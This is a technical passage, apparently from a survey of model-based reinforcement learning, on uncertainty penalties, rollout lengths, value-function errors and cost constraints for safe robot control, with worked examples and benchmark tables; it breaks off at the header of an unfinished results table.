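All four methods have a setting for how pessimistic they are, and in practice no theorem gives its value. The following example adds a corridor to the robot's choices, with a reward of 9 and no actual risk of a fall. The dataset contains five clean trips by the shortcut, 300 by the corridor and 3,000 by the safe route. For each route, u is the 95% upper bound on the risk of a fall, and the table shows the reward minus λu.

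| λ | Shortcut | Corridor | Safe route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | Shortcut |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 | Shortcut |
| 20 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 | Corridor |
| 60 | −17.0 | 8.4 | 7.9 | Corridor |
| 200 | −80.1 | 7.0 | 7.8 | Safe route |

With λ below about 2.3, the planner exploits the model's failure to predict falls, just as it did without a penalty. Above about 112, it picks the route with the most data, even though the corridor is better and 300 trips through it were recorded without incident. Planning then has no advantage over copying the recordings. Any value in between leads the planner to the right route, but the engineer can find those limits only by knowing which routes are safe.

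A λ that works for one dataset may also fail for another. When Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings on each of the 12 D4RL movement datasets, the best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39.08. Part of that spread arises because the uncertainty measure also varied between datasets. Among the six datasets where the best measure was the ensemble's standard deviation, λ still ranged from 0.99 to 37.28.

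With these settings, a MOPO-style method averaged 65.2, compared with 34.2 for MOPO with its original settings in the same code. The higher score was similar to the published averages for MOReL and COMBO, so much of the apparent difference between the methods may have come from tuning. The search also changed the number of models and the length of the rollouts, so the gain didn't come from λ alone.

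This kind of tuning relies on trying policies in the simulator, but an offline engineer can't try them on the real system. Lu and colleagues also tested a rule that adjusts λ during training to keep the penalty near a fixed target. With the same target and rollout length for every task, the average was 49.0, well above MOPO's score but 16 points below the result of tuning for each task. This average is closer to what an engineer could expect without trials.

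Other rules rely on warning signs in the value function. Rigter and colleagues chose RAMBO's settings by the size and stability of its value estimates, and it scored about three points lower on the movement tasks than when they chose by trial. COMBO's rule is to pick the setting that gives simulated actions the lowest values relative to recorded ones. This guards against overestimation but not against excessive caution, so the chosen setting could keep the robot out of the corridor.

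*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) uses two slot machines to show how excessive caution can lead an agent to make the worse choice. The dataset covers only one machine, which pays out half the time. An ensemble is about ten times as uncertain about the other, so a large enough penalty on uncertainty makes the agent always play the familiar machine, even if the other pays out every time.

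NEUBAY drops the penalty and trains on the average over plausible models, a Bayesian approach that lets the agent adapt after deployment. Across 33 datasets, it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new best scores on seven. It did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. In the slot machine example, the agent briefly tries the unfamiliar machine and loses little by doing so, but trying the shortcut could break the robot.

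Researchers now often combine the older methods. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts MOPO's penalty, MOReL's early stopping and COMBO's value update into one framework, so an engineer can use them together. But each part has its own strength setting, and the engineer has to choose all of these settings without testing them in the real environment.

### Limiting how far each update moves the policy

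An agent that can keep collecting data has another option, which is to change its policy slowly enough for the model to keep up. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, limit the ratio between the new and old probability of every action. For a constant C between 1 and 2, each update must satisfy

2 − C ≤ π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s) ≤ C.

With finitely many states and actions and exact value estimates, repeatedly making the best update within this limit provably never makes the policy worse and eventually reaches the best one.

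When the agent improves its policy using a learned model, the error in the new policy's predicted value is at most

N (L_R/γ + K L_P) / (1/D − γ).

N is the average length of an episode and D is the largest ratio by which the update raises any action's probability. L_R and L_P are the model's reward and transition errors, and K limits how sharply values change between similar states. Unlike δ in the simulation lemma, L_R and L_P are averages over states the old policy visits, so the engineer can estimate them from that policy's data. The proof also assumes that one step in the model doesn't magnify small differences between states by much.

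The bound holds only if D is below 1/γ, which is about 1.0101 at γ = 0.99. Raising an action's probability by 0.5% doubles the bound compared with leaving the policy unchanged, and raising it by 1% multiplies the bound by about 100. An action that the policy takes once in 1,000 visits to a state would need more than 600 updates of 1% to reach a probability of 0.5. During those updates, the agent would keep trying the action and adding the results to the model's data, so the robot would discover the shortcut's risk by falling.

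The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, discourages large policy changes instead of forbidding them. It uses the clipping rule from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard model-free method. This rule removes the incentive to move the ratio of new to old action probabilities outside a set range. PPO's range is usually within 10% or 20% of 1, which is far wider than the theorem allows at γ = 0.99.

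On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO and predicted transitions more accurately than an earlier method with similar training losses. But DeepSPI trains its policy on real game steps and uses the model mainly to learn a better representation of the screen. Delgrange and colleagues also tested DreamSPI, a simple variant that trains the policy on steps generated by the model, where model exploitation would occur. DreamSPI learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was below those of the methods trained on real steps.

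## Choosing how many steps to simulate

An engineer can also reduce the effect of model errors by simulating only a few steps at a time. Short rollouts stay close to real data, but a learned value function then has to estimate the rewards after the last simulated step. That estimate can be badly wrong even when the model is exact.

### How errors compound

In a rollout, the model predicts the second step from its own prediction of the first, which is already slightly wrong. Suppose the model's error is at most ε for one step from a correct state, and each model step magnifies a difference between two states by at most a factor L. Unless L is exactly 1, the error after H steps is at most

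ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an approximate form of this limit and credits it to a 2018 paper by Kavosh Asadi and colleagues. For a one-step error of 1 millimetre, the limits in millimetres are:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 209 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100 | 2,610 |

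The error levels off at a centimetre if the motion damps small differences, but it can reach 2.6 metres if the motion magnifies them by 5% per step, as a falling pole might. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) describes multiplicative growth as a common observation. A rollout that drifts away from the data may also enter states where the single-step error is larger, whereas the formula assumes that ε stays the same.

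### Many short rollouts from real states

Several earlier methods started every rollout at the beginning of the task, so they could simulate its later stages only through long chains of predictions. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) instead starts rollouts from real states anywhere in the recorded data. For a 1,000-step task, the agent can replace one full rollout with 200 rollouts of five steps each. It simulates the same number of steps, but no prediction is more than five steps from a real state.

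Their method, MBPO, first trains an ensemble of networks on all the real data collected so far. The current policy then takes a step in the real environment, and MBPO adds the result to the data. Next, it picks many recorded states at random and simulates k steps from each using the current policy, with a randomly chosen network making each prediction. For every real step, it updates the policy 20 to 40 times on these simulated steps, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free method. After a set number of real steps, it retrains the ensemble and repeats the cycle.

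On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. On the one-legged Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from one step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, and predictions over 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation. On Hopper, the policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. This is good evidence that short rollouts leave less room for exploitation, but MBPO also corrects many mistakes by continuing to test its policy in the real environment, which an offline method can't do.

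### What MBPO's bounds recommend

The bounds for MBPO use two kinds of error. The first, ε_m, is the model's average total variation error on states that the data-collecting policy visits, at the time step where this average is largest. The second, ε_π, is the largest total variation distance between the action probabilities of the new policy and the data-collecting policy.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and rollouts cover the whole task, the real return can fall short of the predicted one by at most

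2γ(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4ε_π/(1−γ).

This grows with the square of the effective horizon, as the simulation lemma does. For rollouts of k steps that branch from real states, the bound simplifies to

2[γᵏε_π/(1−γ)² + 2ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)].

The first term shrinks as k grows because the simulated steps follow the new policy, while the recorded states come from the old one. The last term grows because every simulated step adds model error. One more step removes γᵏε_π/(1−γ) from the sum in brackets and adds (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ), which is always larger. If k were chosen from this bound alone, it would therefore be 0, which means not using the model at all.

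Janner and colleagues considered this too pessimistic, because it assumes that the model's error rises by 2ε_π when the policy changes by ε_π. They trained models on one policy's data and measured their error as the policy changed. The error did rise, but more slowly for models with more data. If ε_m′ is the error measured under the new policy, the bound becomes

2[γᵏε_π/(1−γ)² + kε_m′/(1−γ)].

Adding a step now lowers the bound if ε_m′ is less than γᵏε_π. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 11 steps if ε_m′ is 0.09 and 69 steps if it is 0.05. If ε_m′ is above 0.1, the best length is again zero.

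These numbers illustrate the trade-off, but the bound is too loose to guarantee anything about the policy. Even at the best length of 69 steps, it is about 1,690, while no policy can earn more than 100. Janner and colleagues chose their rollout lengths by experiment.

### Stopping where the model is uncertain

A single rollout length can't suit every state. A robot's model may be accurate for 50 steps of steady walking but for only two steps after a stumble. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) therefore stops each rollout when the model becomes too uncertain.

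The MACURA method starts many rollouts from recorded states and measures how much the ensemble's networks disagree about the first step of each. It sets a threshold by taking the 95th percentile of these measurements, averaging it over all rounds so far, and multiplying the average by a factor the engineer chooses. A rollout ends when disagreement reaches this threshold, and MACURA discards the step that reached it. MACURA also limits every rollout to 10 steps, because small errors can add up even when disagreement stays below the threshold.

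MACURA learned faster than MBPO on most tasks and often matched or beat SAC's final performance. On a simulated humanoid, a threshold that was too loose led to model exploitation, as expected. But a very strict threshold also made learning unstable, so stopping as early as possible is not a safe default. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the strict threshold left too narrow a range of simulated data, which made the value function overfit.

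*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) added a limit on uncertainty over the whole rollout. Its method, Infoprop, estimates the uncertainty about the real next state at each step and stops the rollout if either a single step's uncertainty or the running total gets too high. Infoprop also removes most of the extra randomness that comes from switching between networks whose predictions differ. On Hopper, its rollouts of up to 100 steps matched the real data better than MBPO's 11-step rollouts did. On the humanoid, learning was again unstable.

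Infoprop assumes that the networks have no important shared bias where it treats their predictions as reliable. In the earlier cart example, all five networks failed to account for the table's slope, so neither of Infoprop's limits would stop the rollout.

Making fewer predictions also reduces compounding. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) uses a model that predicts the result of several actions at once, so with chunks of five actions, a 100-step rollout needs 20 predictions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) introduces a model that predicts the state any chosen number of steps ahead in a single prediction. It learns longer predictions partly from its own shorter ones, so errors can still carry over during training. If a model skips intermediate states, the designer also has to make sure it predicts any collision along the way.

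### When a perfect model makes learning fail

If model errors were the only problem, a more accurate model would always help. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model in MOBILE with the true simulator and leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged. MOBILE is a leading offline method that, like MOPO, lowers rewards where the model is uncertain. The true simulator has no uncertainty, so the penalty is zero, and methods that differ only in their penalties become identical.

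The table gives average scores on nine D4RL datasets, where a score of 100 matches an expert. The last two columns are for RAVL, the fix Sims and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
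| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

On five of the nine datasets, MOBILE's score fell by more than 80% when it trained in a perfect model. The failure came from the way these methods combine short rollouts with a value function. They train the value function Q with the update

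Q(s,a) ← r + γQ(s′,a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. The update changes the value at s and uses the value at s′ as part of its target.

Suppose a robot moves at most 1 metre per step, the data covers the first 10 metres of a corridor, and every rollout lasts five steps. A rollout can end 15 metres along, but it can't get past 14 metres before its last step. Positions between 14 and 15 metres therefore appear only as next states. Training uses their estimated values as targets but never updates those values using what happens there. Sims and colleagues call these positions edge-of-reach states.

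If the network rates such a position too highly, the policy learns to head for it, and no simulated step from there can correct the mistake. The error can also grow with each update, because one network produces all the values, so raising the value at 14 metres can raise the value at 15 metres too. Suppose the network always rates 15 metres 2% higher than 14 metres, the reward is 1 per step and γ is 0.99. Each update then sets the value at 14 metres to 1 plus 0.99 × 1.02 times its previous value. Starting from zero, the value reaches about 1.75 million after 1,000 updates, although no policy can earn more than 100.

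Sims and colleagues found this kind of explosion when they trained with a learned model and no penalty. Estimated values passed 10¹⁰, which would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step. But rewards in the simulated rollouts averaged between 2 and 5, close to the real ones, so an overoptimistic model could not explain the values.

Sims and colleagues then isolated the cause in a small two-dimensional world, using its true dynamics and 10-step rollouts for a 30-step task. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training, but the policy later began heading for states with untested value estimates. It eventually ignored the reward and went to an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When they inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, about 0.4% of the states in training, the policy learned the task.

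### Taking the lowest of several value estimates

An engineer normally doesn't know the correct values, so RAVL trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate in each target:

Qₙ(s,a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′,a′).

Value functions tend to disagree more in states where they have had no updates than in states where they have had many, so taking their minimum lowers the target most at edge-of-reach states. RAVL also includes a training term that keeps the value functions different from one another. On most datasets, it used 10 value functions and rollouts of one or five steps.

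Replacing the learned model with the true simulator changed RAVL's average over the nine datasets from 93.8 to 96.0 and MOBILE's from 96.7 to 38.5. Sims and colleagues retuned RAVL's diversity setting for the true simulator, which gave RAVL some advantage. But retuning the strength of MOBILE's penalty could not have helped, because the penalty was zero in the true simulator.

Given these results, MOPO's penalty, which was intended to prevent model exploitation, may have worked largely by keeping the policy away from edge-of-reach states. The penalty was positively correlated with the disagreement among RAVL's value functions, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.49 on three datasets. Both the penalty and the disagreement tend to be higher far from the data. A pessimistic method's high D4RL score is therefore weak evidence that its penalty will protect a robot whose model is seriously wrong.

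RAVL doesn't solve model exploitation either. In the shortcut example, the model predicts no falls, so the simulated robot can cross any number of times. All the value functions learn from those crossings and assign the shortcut a value of 10, so taking their minimum changes almost nothing. Sims and colleagues treat model error as a separate problem and suggest adding an uncertainty penalty where model error matters.

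### The case for long rollouts

Longer rollouts also reduce the policy's dependence on untested values. If the value function learns backwards from the end of a rollout of H steps, its estimate for the first state is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ,

where Q is the estimated value at the end. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 in Q adds about 95 to the first state's value after five steps, 53 after 64 steps, and 0.6 after 512 steps. The estimate then depends mainly on the simulated rewards, so the model has to stay accurate for longer.

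NEUBAY, Ni and colleagues' method without an uncertainty penalty, uses long rollouts for this reason. It has 100 networks and uses the same one throughout a rollout. It stops a rollout only when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset, or when the episode ends. Each network includes layer normalisation, which rescales its internal signals and so limits how far one predicted step can move the state. In a test on the half-cheetah, predictions without layer normalisation began to grow uncontrollably after about 10 steps.

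On 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th-percentile rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. Ni and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds, which shortened the rollouts. The table shows average scores on the D4RL movement datasets and on similar datasets from NeoRL, which have narrower coverage.

| Share of recorded steps within the threshold | D4RL | NeoRL |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.1 | 64.7 |
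| 99.9% | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 99% | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 90% | 22.5 | 16.7 |

When NEUBAY's performance collapsed under the stricter thresholds, its value estimates were far too high. But NEUBAY has no penalty to keep those estimates down, so this result doesn't show that every method needs long rollouts. RAVL learned well with rollouts of one to five steps.

NEUBAY set new best scores on seven of the 33 datasets, and three of these were statistically significant. But its average was lower than that of the best competing model-based method on all four groups of tasks: 80.1 against 83.6 on D4RL movement, 64.7 against 73.3 on NeoRL, 21.1 against 28.1 on tasks with a robotic hand, and 28.8 against 64.9 in the mazes. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment.

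The results also depended strongly on the data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of 11 low-quality datasets, five of seven medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and only three of 15 with narrow coverage. The narrow datasets matter most for safety, because operators who run a machine cautiously produce data like this.

### When trying the unseen option is dangerous

In Ni and colleagues' slot machine example, a heavily penalised agent never tries the unseen machine, while NEUBAY tries it briefly, remembers the result and then stays with the better machine. If the familiar machine pays out half the time and the unseen one is equally likely to pay out always or never, trying the unseen machine once and then playing the better one averages 74.75 payouts over 100 plays, compared with 50 from always playing the familiar machine.

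This argument depends on a bad trial doing little harm. Suppose instead that the unseen machine always pays in nine out of ten plausible models, but in the tenth the first play destroys the robot and ends the game. Trying it still gives an average of 90 payouts, so an agent that maximises average return accepts a 10% chance of destroying the robot. It would refuse only if the designer set the penalty for losing the robot above 400 payouts.

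A large penalty works only if the agent's models include the disaster. Suppose every fall rate for the shortcut was equally likely before the robot collected any data. After five crossings without a fall, an exact Bayesian calculation gives an average fall rate of one in seven. The shortcut is then worth about 1.4, so the robot takes the safe route, worth 8. But an ensemble fitted to the recorded frequencies, however large, would still value the shortcut at 10, so using it in place of the full range of plausible models is dangerous here.

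NEUBAY's benchmark scores measure return, so they don't show how many accidents happened while the agent was adapting. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring uncertainty penalties in safety-critical settings, where long rollouts can still be useful. They describe ADM-v2, a 2026 method that simulates entire episodes of up to 1,000 steps and adds an uncertainty penalty. In its tests, long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong, while very long rollouts could hurt performance when it was weak.

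### Hazards beyond the last step

Short rollouts can also miss a danger that the model would have predicted correctly. Suppose a delivery robot needs 20 steps to stop, but each rollout lasts only five. If a rollout starts 15 steps from a staircase, the robot is already too close to stop, but the rollout ends before it falls. The policy can learn about the danger only through the value function, which has to learn it from rollouts that start nearer the stairs. If the robot never came within five steps of the stairs in the recorded data, no rollout includes a fall.

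Allowing longer rollouts may not help, because an uncertainty threshold could stop them before they reach the stairs. The effect on the policy depends on how the method treats the stop. MACURA discards the uncertain step and uses the value function to estimate the remaining return, so the policy may never learn that heading toward the stairs is dangerous. MOReL treats entering an uncertain region as a very bad outcome, so the policy learns to avoid it. Starting some rollouts at critical moments, such as just before a turn near the stairs, also helps if the model can predict a fall.

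### Which length to choose

If the agent can keep collecting real data and failed trials do little harm, single-step rollouts from recorded states are a sensible starting point. The engineer can lengthen them as long as real performance improves, and use a disagreement threshold to stop rollouts early where the model is unreliable. If failed trials do little harm but the existing data is poor, long rollouts without a penalty may produce better behaviour than a cautious method.

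With a fixed dataset, the engineer should check the value estimates before blaming the model. If no reward exceeds 10 and γ is 0.99, no true value can exceed 1,000. A higher estimate means the value function is wrong, even if every simulated reward looks reasonable. Taking the lowest of several value estimates can correct this, but the engineer still needs a separate defence against model errors.

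If a failure could injure someone, the engineer should keep the penalty and treat a rollout that stops because the model is uncertain as a bad outcome. The rollouts should also be long enough to show the consequences of acting too late, which for the delivery robot means at least 20 steps. The safe horizon from the simulation lemma limits how far ahead the discounted rewards should count, so it doesn't determine how many steps to simulate. If the model isn't accurate for 20 steps, the engineer can lower the robot's speed until it can stop within the distance the model predicts reliably.

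## Enforcing safety limits when the model also predicts the danger

A pessimistic penalty lowers the estimated value of plans with uncertain outcomes, but it doesn't limit how much harm the policy may do. The designer can set that limit separately. If the agent uses a learned model to predict the harm, errors in the model can make a policy appear to stay within the limit when it doesn't.

### Putting a price on cost

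In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward J(π) among those whose expected total cost J_c(π) is at most a budget d. Designers often assign a cost of 1 to each step in which the robot touches an obstacle.

The usual method gives cost a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises

J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

and after each round of training the price changes to

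λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

where η sets the size of the change. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose a delivery robot driving at speed v earns a reward of 40v and has an expected cost of 4v², with a cost limit of 25. If the robot maximizes reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a penalty weight, its best speed is 5/λ. At λ = 1, it drives at 5 and its cost is 100, which is over the limit, so λ increases. At λ = 4, it drives at 1.25 and its cost is 6.25, which is under the limit, so λ decreases. The weight settles at λ = 2, where the speed is 2.5, the reward is 100 and the cost is exactly 25. The cost reaches the limit because driving faster always earns more reward.

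### Why cost errors become violations

Now suppose the learned model predicts only 80% of the true cost. The robot speeds up to about 2.8, where the predicted cost is 25 but the real cost is 31.25. To keep the real cost at 25, the engineer would have to limit the predicted cost to 20. The reward rises from 100 to about 112, so the engineer couldn't detect the problem from the reward alone.

If the model predicted every policy's reward at 80% of its true value, it would still rank the policies correctly and the agent would choose the same one. The same error in the predicted cost can lead the agent to break a safety limit even when the ranking is correct, because the limit depends on the actual level of the cost.

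Cost errors that average zero can also lead to violations. Suppose 20 fast policies each have a true cost of 30, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. Each policy has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the limit of 25, so there is about a 97% chance that at least one does. If the fast policies earn more reward than those that really meet the limit, the optimiser will then pick a fast policy that violates it.

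Errors in predicted motion and predicted cost can also have the same source. Wang and colleagues warn that shared representations and data can make a model fail at both prediction and evaluation. For example, a model that has lost track of a hidden obstacle also predicts no cost for driving into it.

If the engineer updates the penalty weight using the model's predicted safety cost, the weight stops rising when the real cost is 31.25. Using the cost measured in real trials instead raises the weight to 2.5 and brings the real cost down to 25. But this correction works only because the robot first exceeds the safety limit in reality.

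### Adding a margin for uncertainty

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the simulation lemma to cost. Suppose u(s,a) is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action, and β is the most that one unit of error can add to future cost. If a policy keeps the total of

c(s,a) + γβu(s,a)

within the budget in the model, it also keeps the real cost within the budget. This is the argument behind MOPO's reward penalty, with the penalty added to the cost instead.

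For an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, they prove that it is enough to use

u(s,a) = √[|S| ln(4|S||A|/p) / 8n(s,a)],

where n(s,a) is the number of times the data contains that action in that state, and p is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 64 states, four actions and p = 5%, an action needs about 794,000 tries in a state before u falls to 0.01. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that with such a large penalty there may be no policy that meets the budget.

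Their practical method, CAP, uses κu as the penalty and adjusts κ after each real episode:

κ ← max(0, κ + α(real cost − d)).

In the speed example, κ starts at 0 and the real cost is 31.25. With α = 0.1, κ rises by 0.625 after the first episode and keeps rising until the real cost falls to 25. Here u only has to be above zero and doesn't have to match the model's error.

In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, CAP earned close to the best possible reward and never broke the limit during training, while versions with a fixed κ did. Ma and colleagues then tested CAP on HalfCheetah, where the cost was speed and the limit was half an expert's average, and on a car-racing game with a cost of 1 for each step when a wheel skidded. The table compares CAP with two model-free methods, PPO with a multiplier and FOCOPS. Final figures are averages over the last 10 training episodes.

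| Task and limit | Method | Training steps | Final reward | Final cost | Training episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 152 | CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 |
| | PPO with multiplier | 1 million | 1,437 | 150.7 | 108.0 |
| | FOCOPS | 1 million | 1,591 | 160.2 | 202.8 |
| Car racing, 0 | CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |
| | PPO with multiplier | 1 million | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101.3 |
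| | FOCOPS | 1 million | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581.0 |

Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, so CAP broke the limit in fewer than two of 100 episodes on HalfCheetah but in about 93 of 200 in car racing. The limit in car racing was zero, and the real cost can't be negative, so κ could rise but never fall.

Engineers who train a policy in a simulator and then move it to a real robot have a similar problem. They often use domain randomisation, training one policy on many copies of the simulator with different friction, mass and other properties. If the constraint applies to the average cost across copies, a policy with costs of 5, 10, 15, 25 and 70 in five copies meets a budget of 25. But its real cost will be about 70 if the robot behaves like the last copy.

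*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the real cost exceeds this average by at most γL/(1−γ) times the average distance between the simulated and real next states, where L limits how sharply future cost can change between nearby states. Unlike total variation, this distance is small when a prediction is only slightly off.

The real next state isn't known in advance, so SPiDR tries each action in several copies of the simulator and adds up the variances of the predicted next states. It then adds λ times this sum to the cost, where λ is now a fixed penalty strength. In the earlier cart example, the variances were 0.0002 for Push A and 0.32 for Push B, so with λ = 10, SPiDR would add 0.002 to the cost of Push A and 3.2 to that of Push B.

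If SPiDR's penalty is large enough to cover the gap between simulation and reality, any policy that meets the safety limit in simulation also meets it on the robot. But like ensemble disagreement, the penalty misses errors that every copy of the simulator shares. SPiDR trains its policies entirely in simulation, so violations during training harmed nobody. In tests on two real robots, SPiDR's policies met their limits and performed as well as or better than policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation.

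*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cost penalty to guarantee that the agent stays within the safety limit in every real training episode, provided the agent starts with a safe policy.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

An agent that is pessimistic about everything may never try anything new. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which addresses this by being optimistic about reward and pessimistic only about cost. LAMBDA draws five plausible models, runs the policy for 15 steps in each, and uses value functions to estimate the reward and cost after that. It then takes the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate, which can come from different models.

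If the five cost estimates are 18, 20, 22, 24 and 27, their average of 22.2 is within a budget of 25, but the highest is not. The multiplier then increases the penalty on cost until the highest estimate is within the budget. This method also fails to correct an error that all five models share.

LAMBDA's tests used six Safety Gym tasks, in which simulated robots reach goals, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding obstacles. The robots saw only camera images. The limit on safety cost was 25 per 1,000-step episode. In evaluation after training, LAMBDA's average cost ranged from 9.1 to 23.1 across the tasks, and it was the only one of four methods to meet the limit on every task.

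Its reward averaged 1.53 times that of PPO trained without a limit, but most of this came from one task with a four-legged robot. On the other five tasks, its reward averaged 0.75 times PPO's. The model-free method CPO averaged 0.98 times PPO's reward on those five tasks but broke the limit on all of them.

When the researchers averaged over the five models instead of taking the highest estimates, the policies were less safe and earned less reward. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, however, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) trained five cost value functions and used their average, because they found that using the highest estimate in the training targets made the policy too cautious.

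The difference may come from where each method takes the maximum. Latyshev and colleagues tested the maximum inside the training targets, where an overestimate can carry over into the next update. They also found that using the lowest estimate led to dangerous violations. RAVL takes the lowest of several value estimates, which is cautious for reward but incautious for cost.

### When it is already too late to stop

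Once the delivery robot is too close to the staircase to stop, it will fall whatever action it takes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls such states irrecoverable. The engineer lists only the states that count as failures, such as lying at the bottom of the stairs, and the agent uses its model to work out which earlier states make failure unavoidable.

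In their method, SMBPO, a simulated failure lasts for ever and costs C at every step. Suppose failure always follows within H steps of entering an irrecoverable state. An action that leads there earns at most r_max per step for H steps and then −C for ever, while a safe action can earn at least r_min for ever. The safe action always has the higher value if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 20, the penalty C needs to be only just above 0.22, because it never ends and the robot also loses all its future rewards.

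The formula assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. If a fast route earns 1 per step but has a 1% chance of ending in a fall, its value is almost 99, while a safe route that earns 0.9 per step is worth 90, so the robot would accept the risk. Thomas and colleagues outline a version for random environments but didn't test it.

To allow for model error, the theory uses a set of possible next states and plans for the worst of them. If the set always contains the real next state, the agent provably chooses a safe action whenever some action has a worst-case value of at least r_min/(1−γ). The theorem doesn't cover the version that was tested, which averaged over an ensemble because planning for the worst was too cautious and seemed to hinder exploration.

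That version used MBPO with rollouts of 10 steps, half the 20 steps the delivery robot needs to stop. Thomas and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots and counted every failure during training, such as a fall. SMBPO roughly matched or exceeded the reward of four model-free safety methods, with far fewer failures. MBPO without the penalty also learned quickly but failed more often. Raising C reduced failures further but slowed learning.

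### Planning within a limit

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds cost predictions to a Dreamer model. In one version, the agent plans at every step. It samples 500 action sequences, predicts 15 steps of each, and scales the predicted cost up to a full episode. If enough sequences are within the cost limit, it keeps the ones with the highest reward. Otherwise, it keeps the ones with the lowest cost. It then samples new sequences around those it kept, for six rounds in all.

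Huang and colleagues wanted a cost of zero but set the limit at 2.0 for tasks with images. Their cost model predicted small positive values even in safe states, so with a limit of zero the planner could have rejected every action sequence. An average prediction of 0.002 per step reaches the 2.0 limit over a 1,000-step episode.

Another version trains a policy inside the model instead. On five image-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost when both had a cost limit of 2.0. In the car-racing game, its cost was 0.04, against 580.1 for the standard DreamerV3 agent, and its reward was less than 2% lower. On a harder racing task, its cost was 0.43 against 56.4, and its reward was about 21% lower. In a driving simulator, it reached its destination in all 10 tests on the road it had trained on, with a cost of 2.2.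 All these figures are for the finished policy.

A fixed safety limit is hard to choose when the planner looks only a few steps ahead. Latyshev and colleagues used three-step plans, and a limit of one violation per plan would have allowed about 70 violations in 200 steps. When they added a value function to estimate cost beyond those three steps, its early estimates were so high that the planner rejected most plans and the agent hardly explored.

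SPOWL compares each plan with what the trained policy would do. A plan qualifies only if its predicted reward is at least as high as the policy's average and its predicted cost is no higher. If the model underestimates both costs by the same proportion, such as 20%, the comparison is still correct. But a plan only has to be as safe as the policy, which may itself exceed the cost limit.

The table shows results for four of the seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks they tested, after 5 million steps. Each cell gives SPOWL's figure, then SafeDreamer's.

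| Task | Reward | Final cost per episode | Training cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
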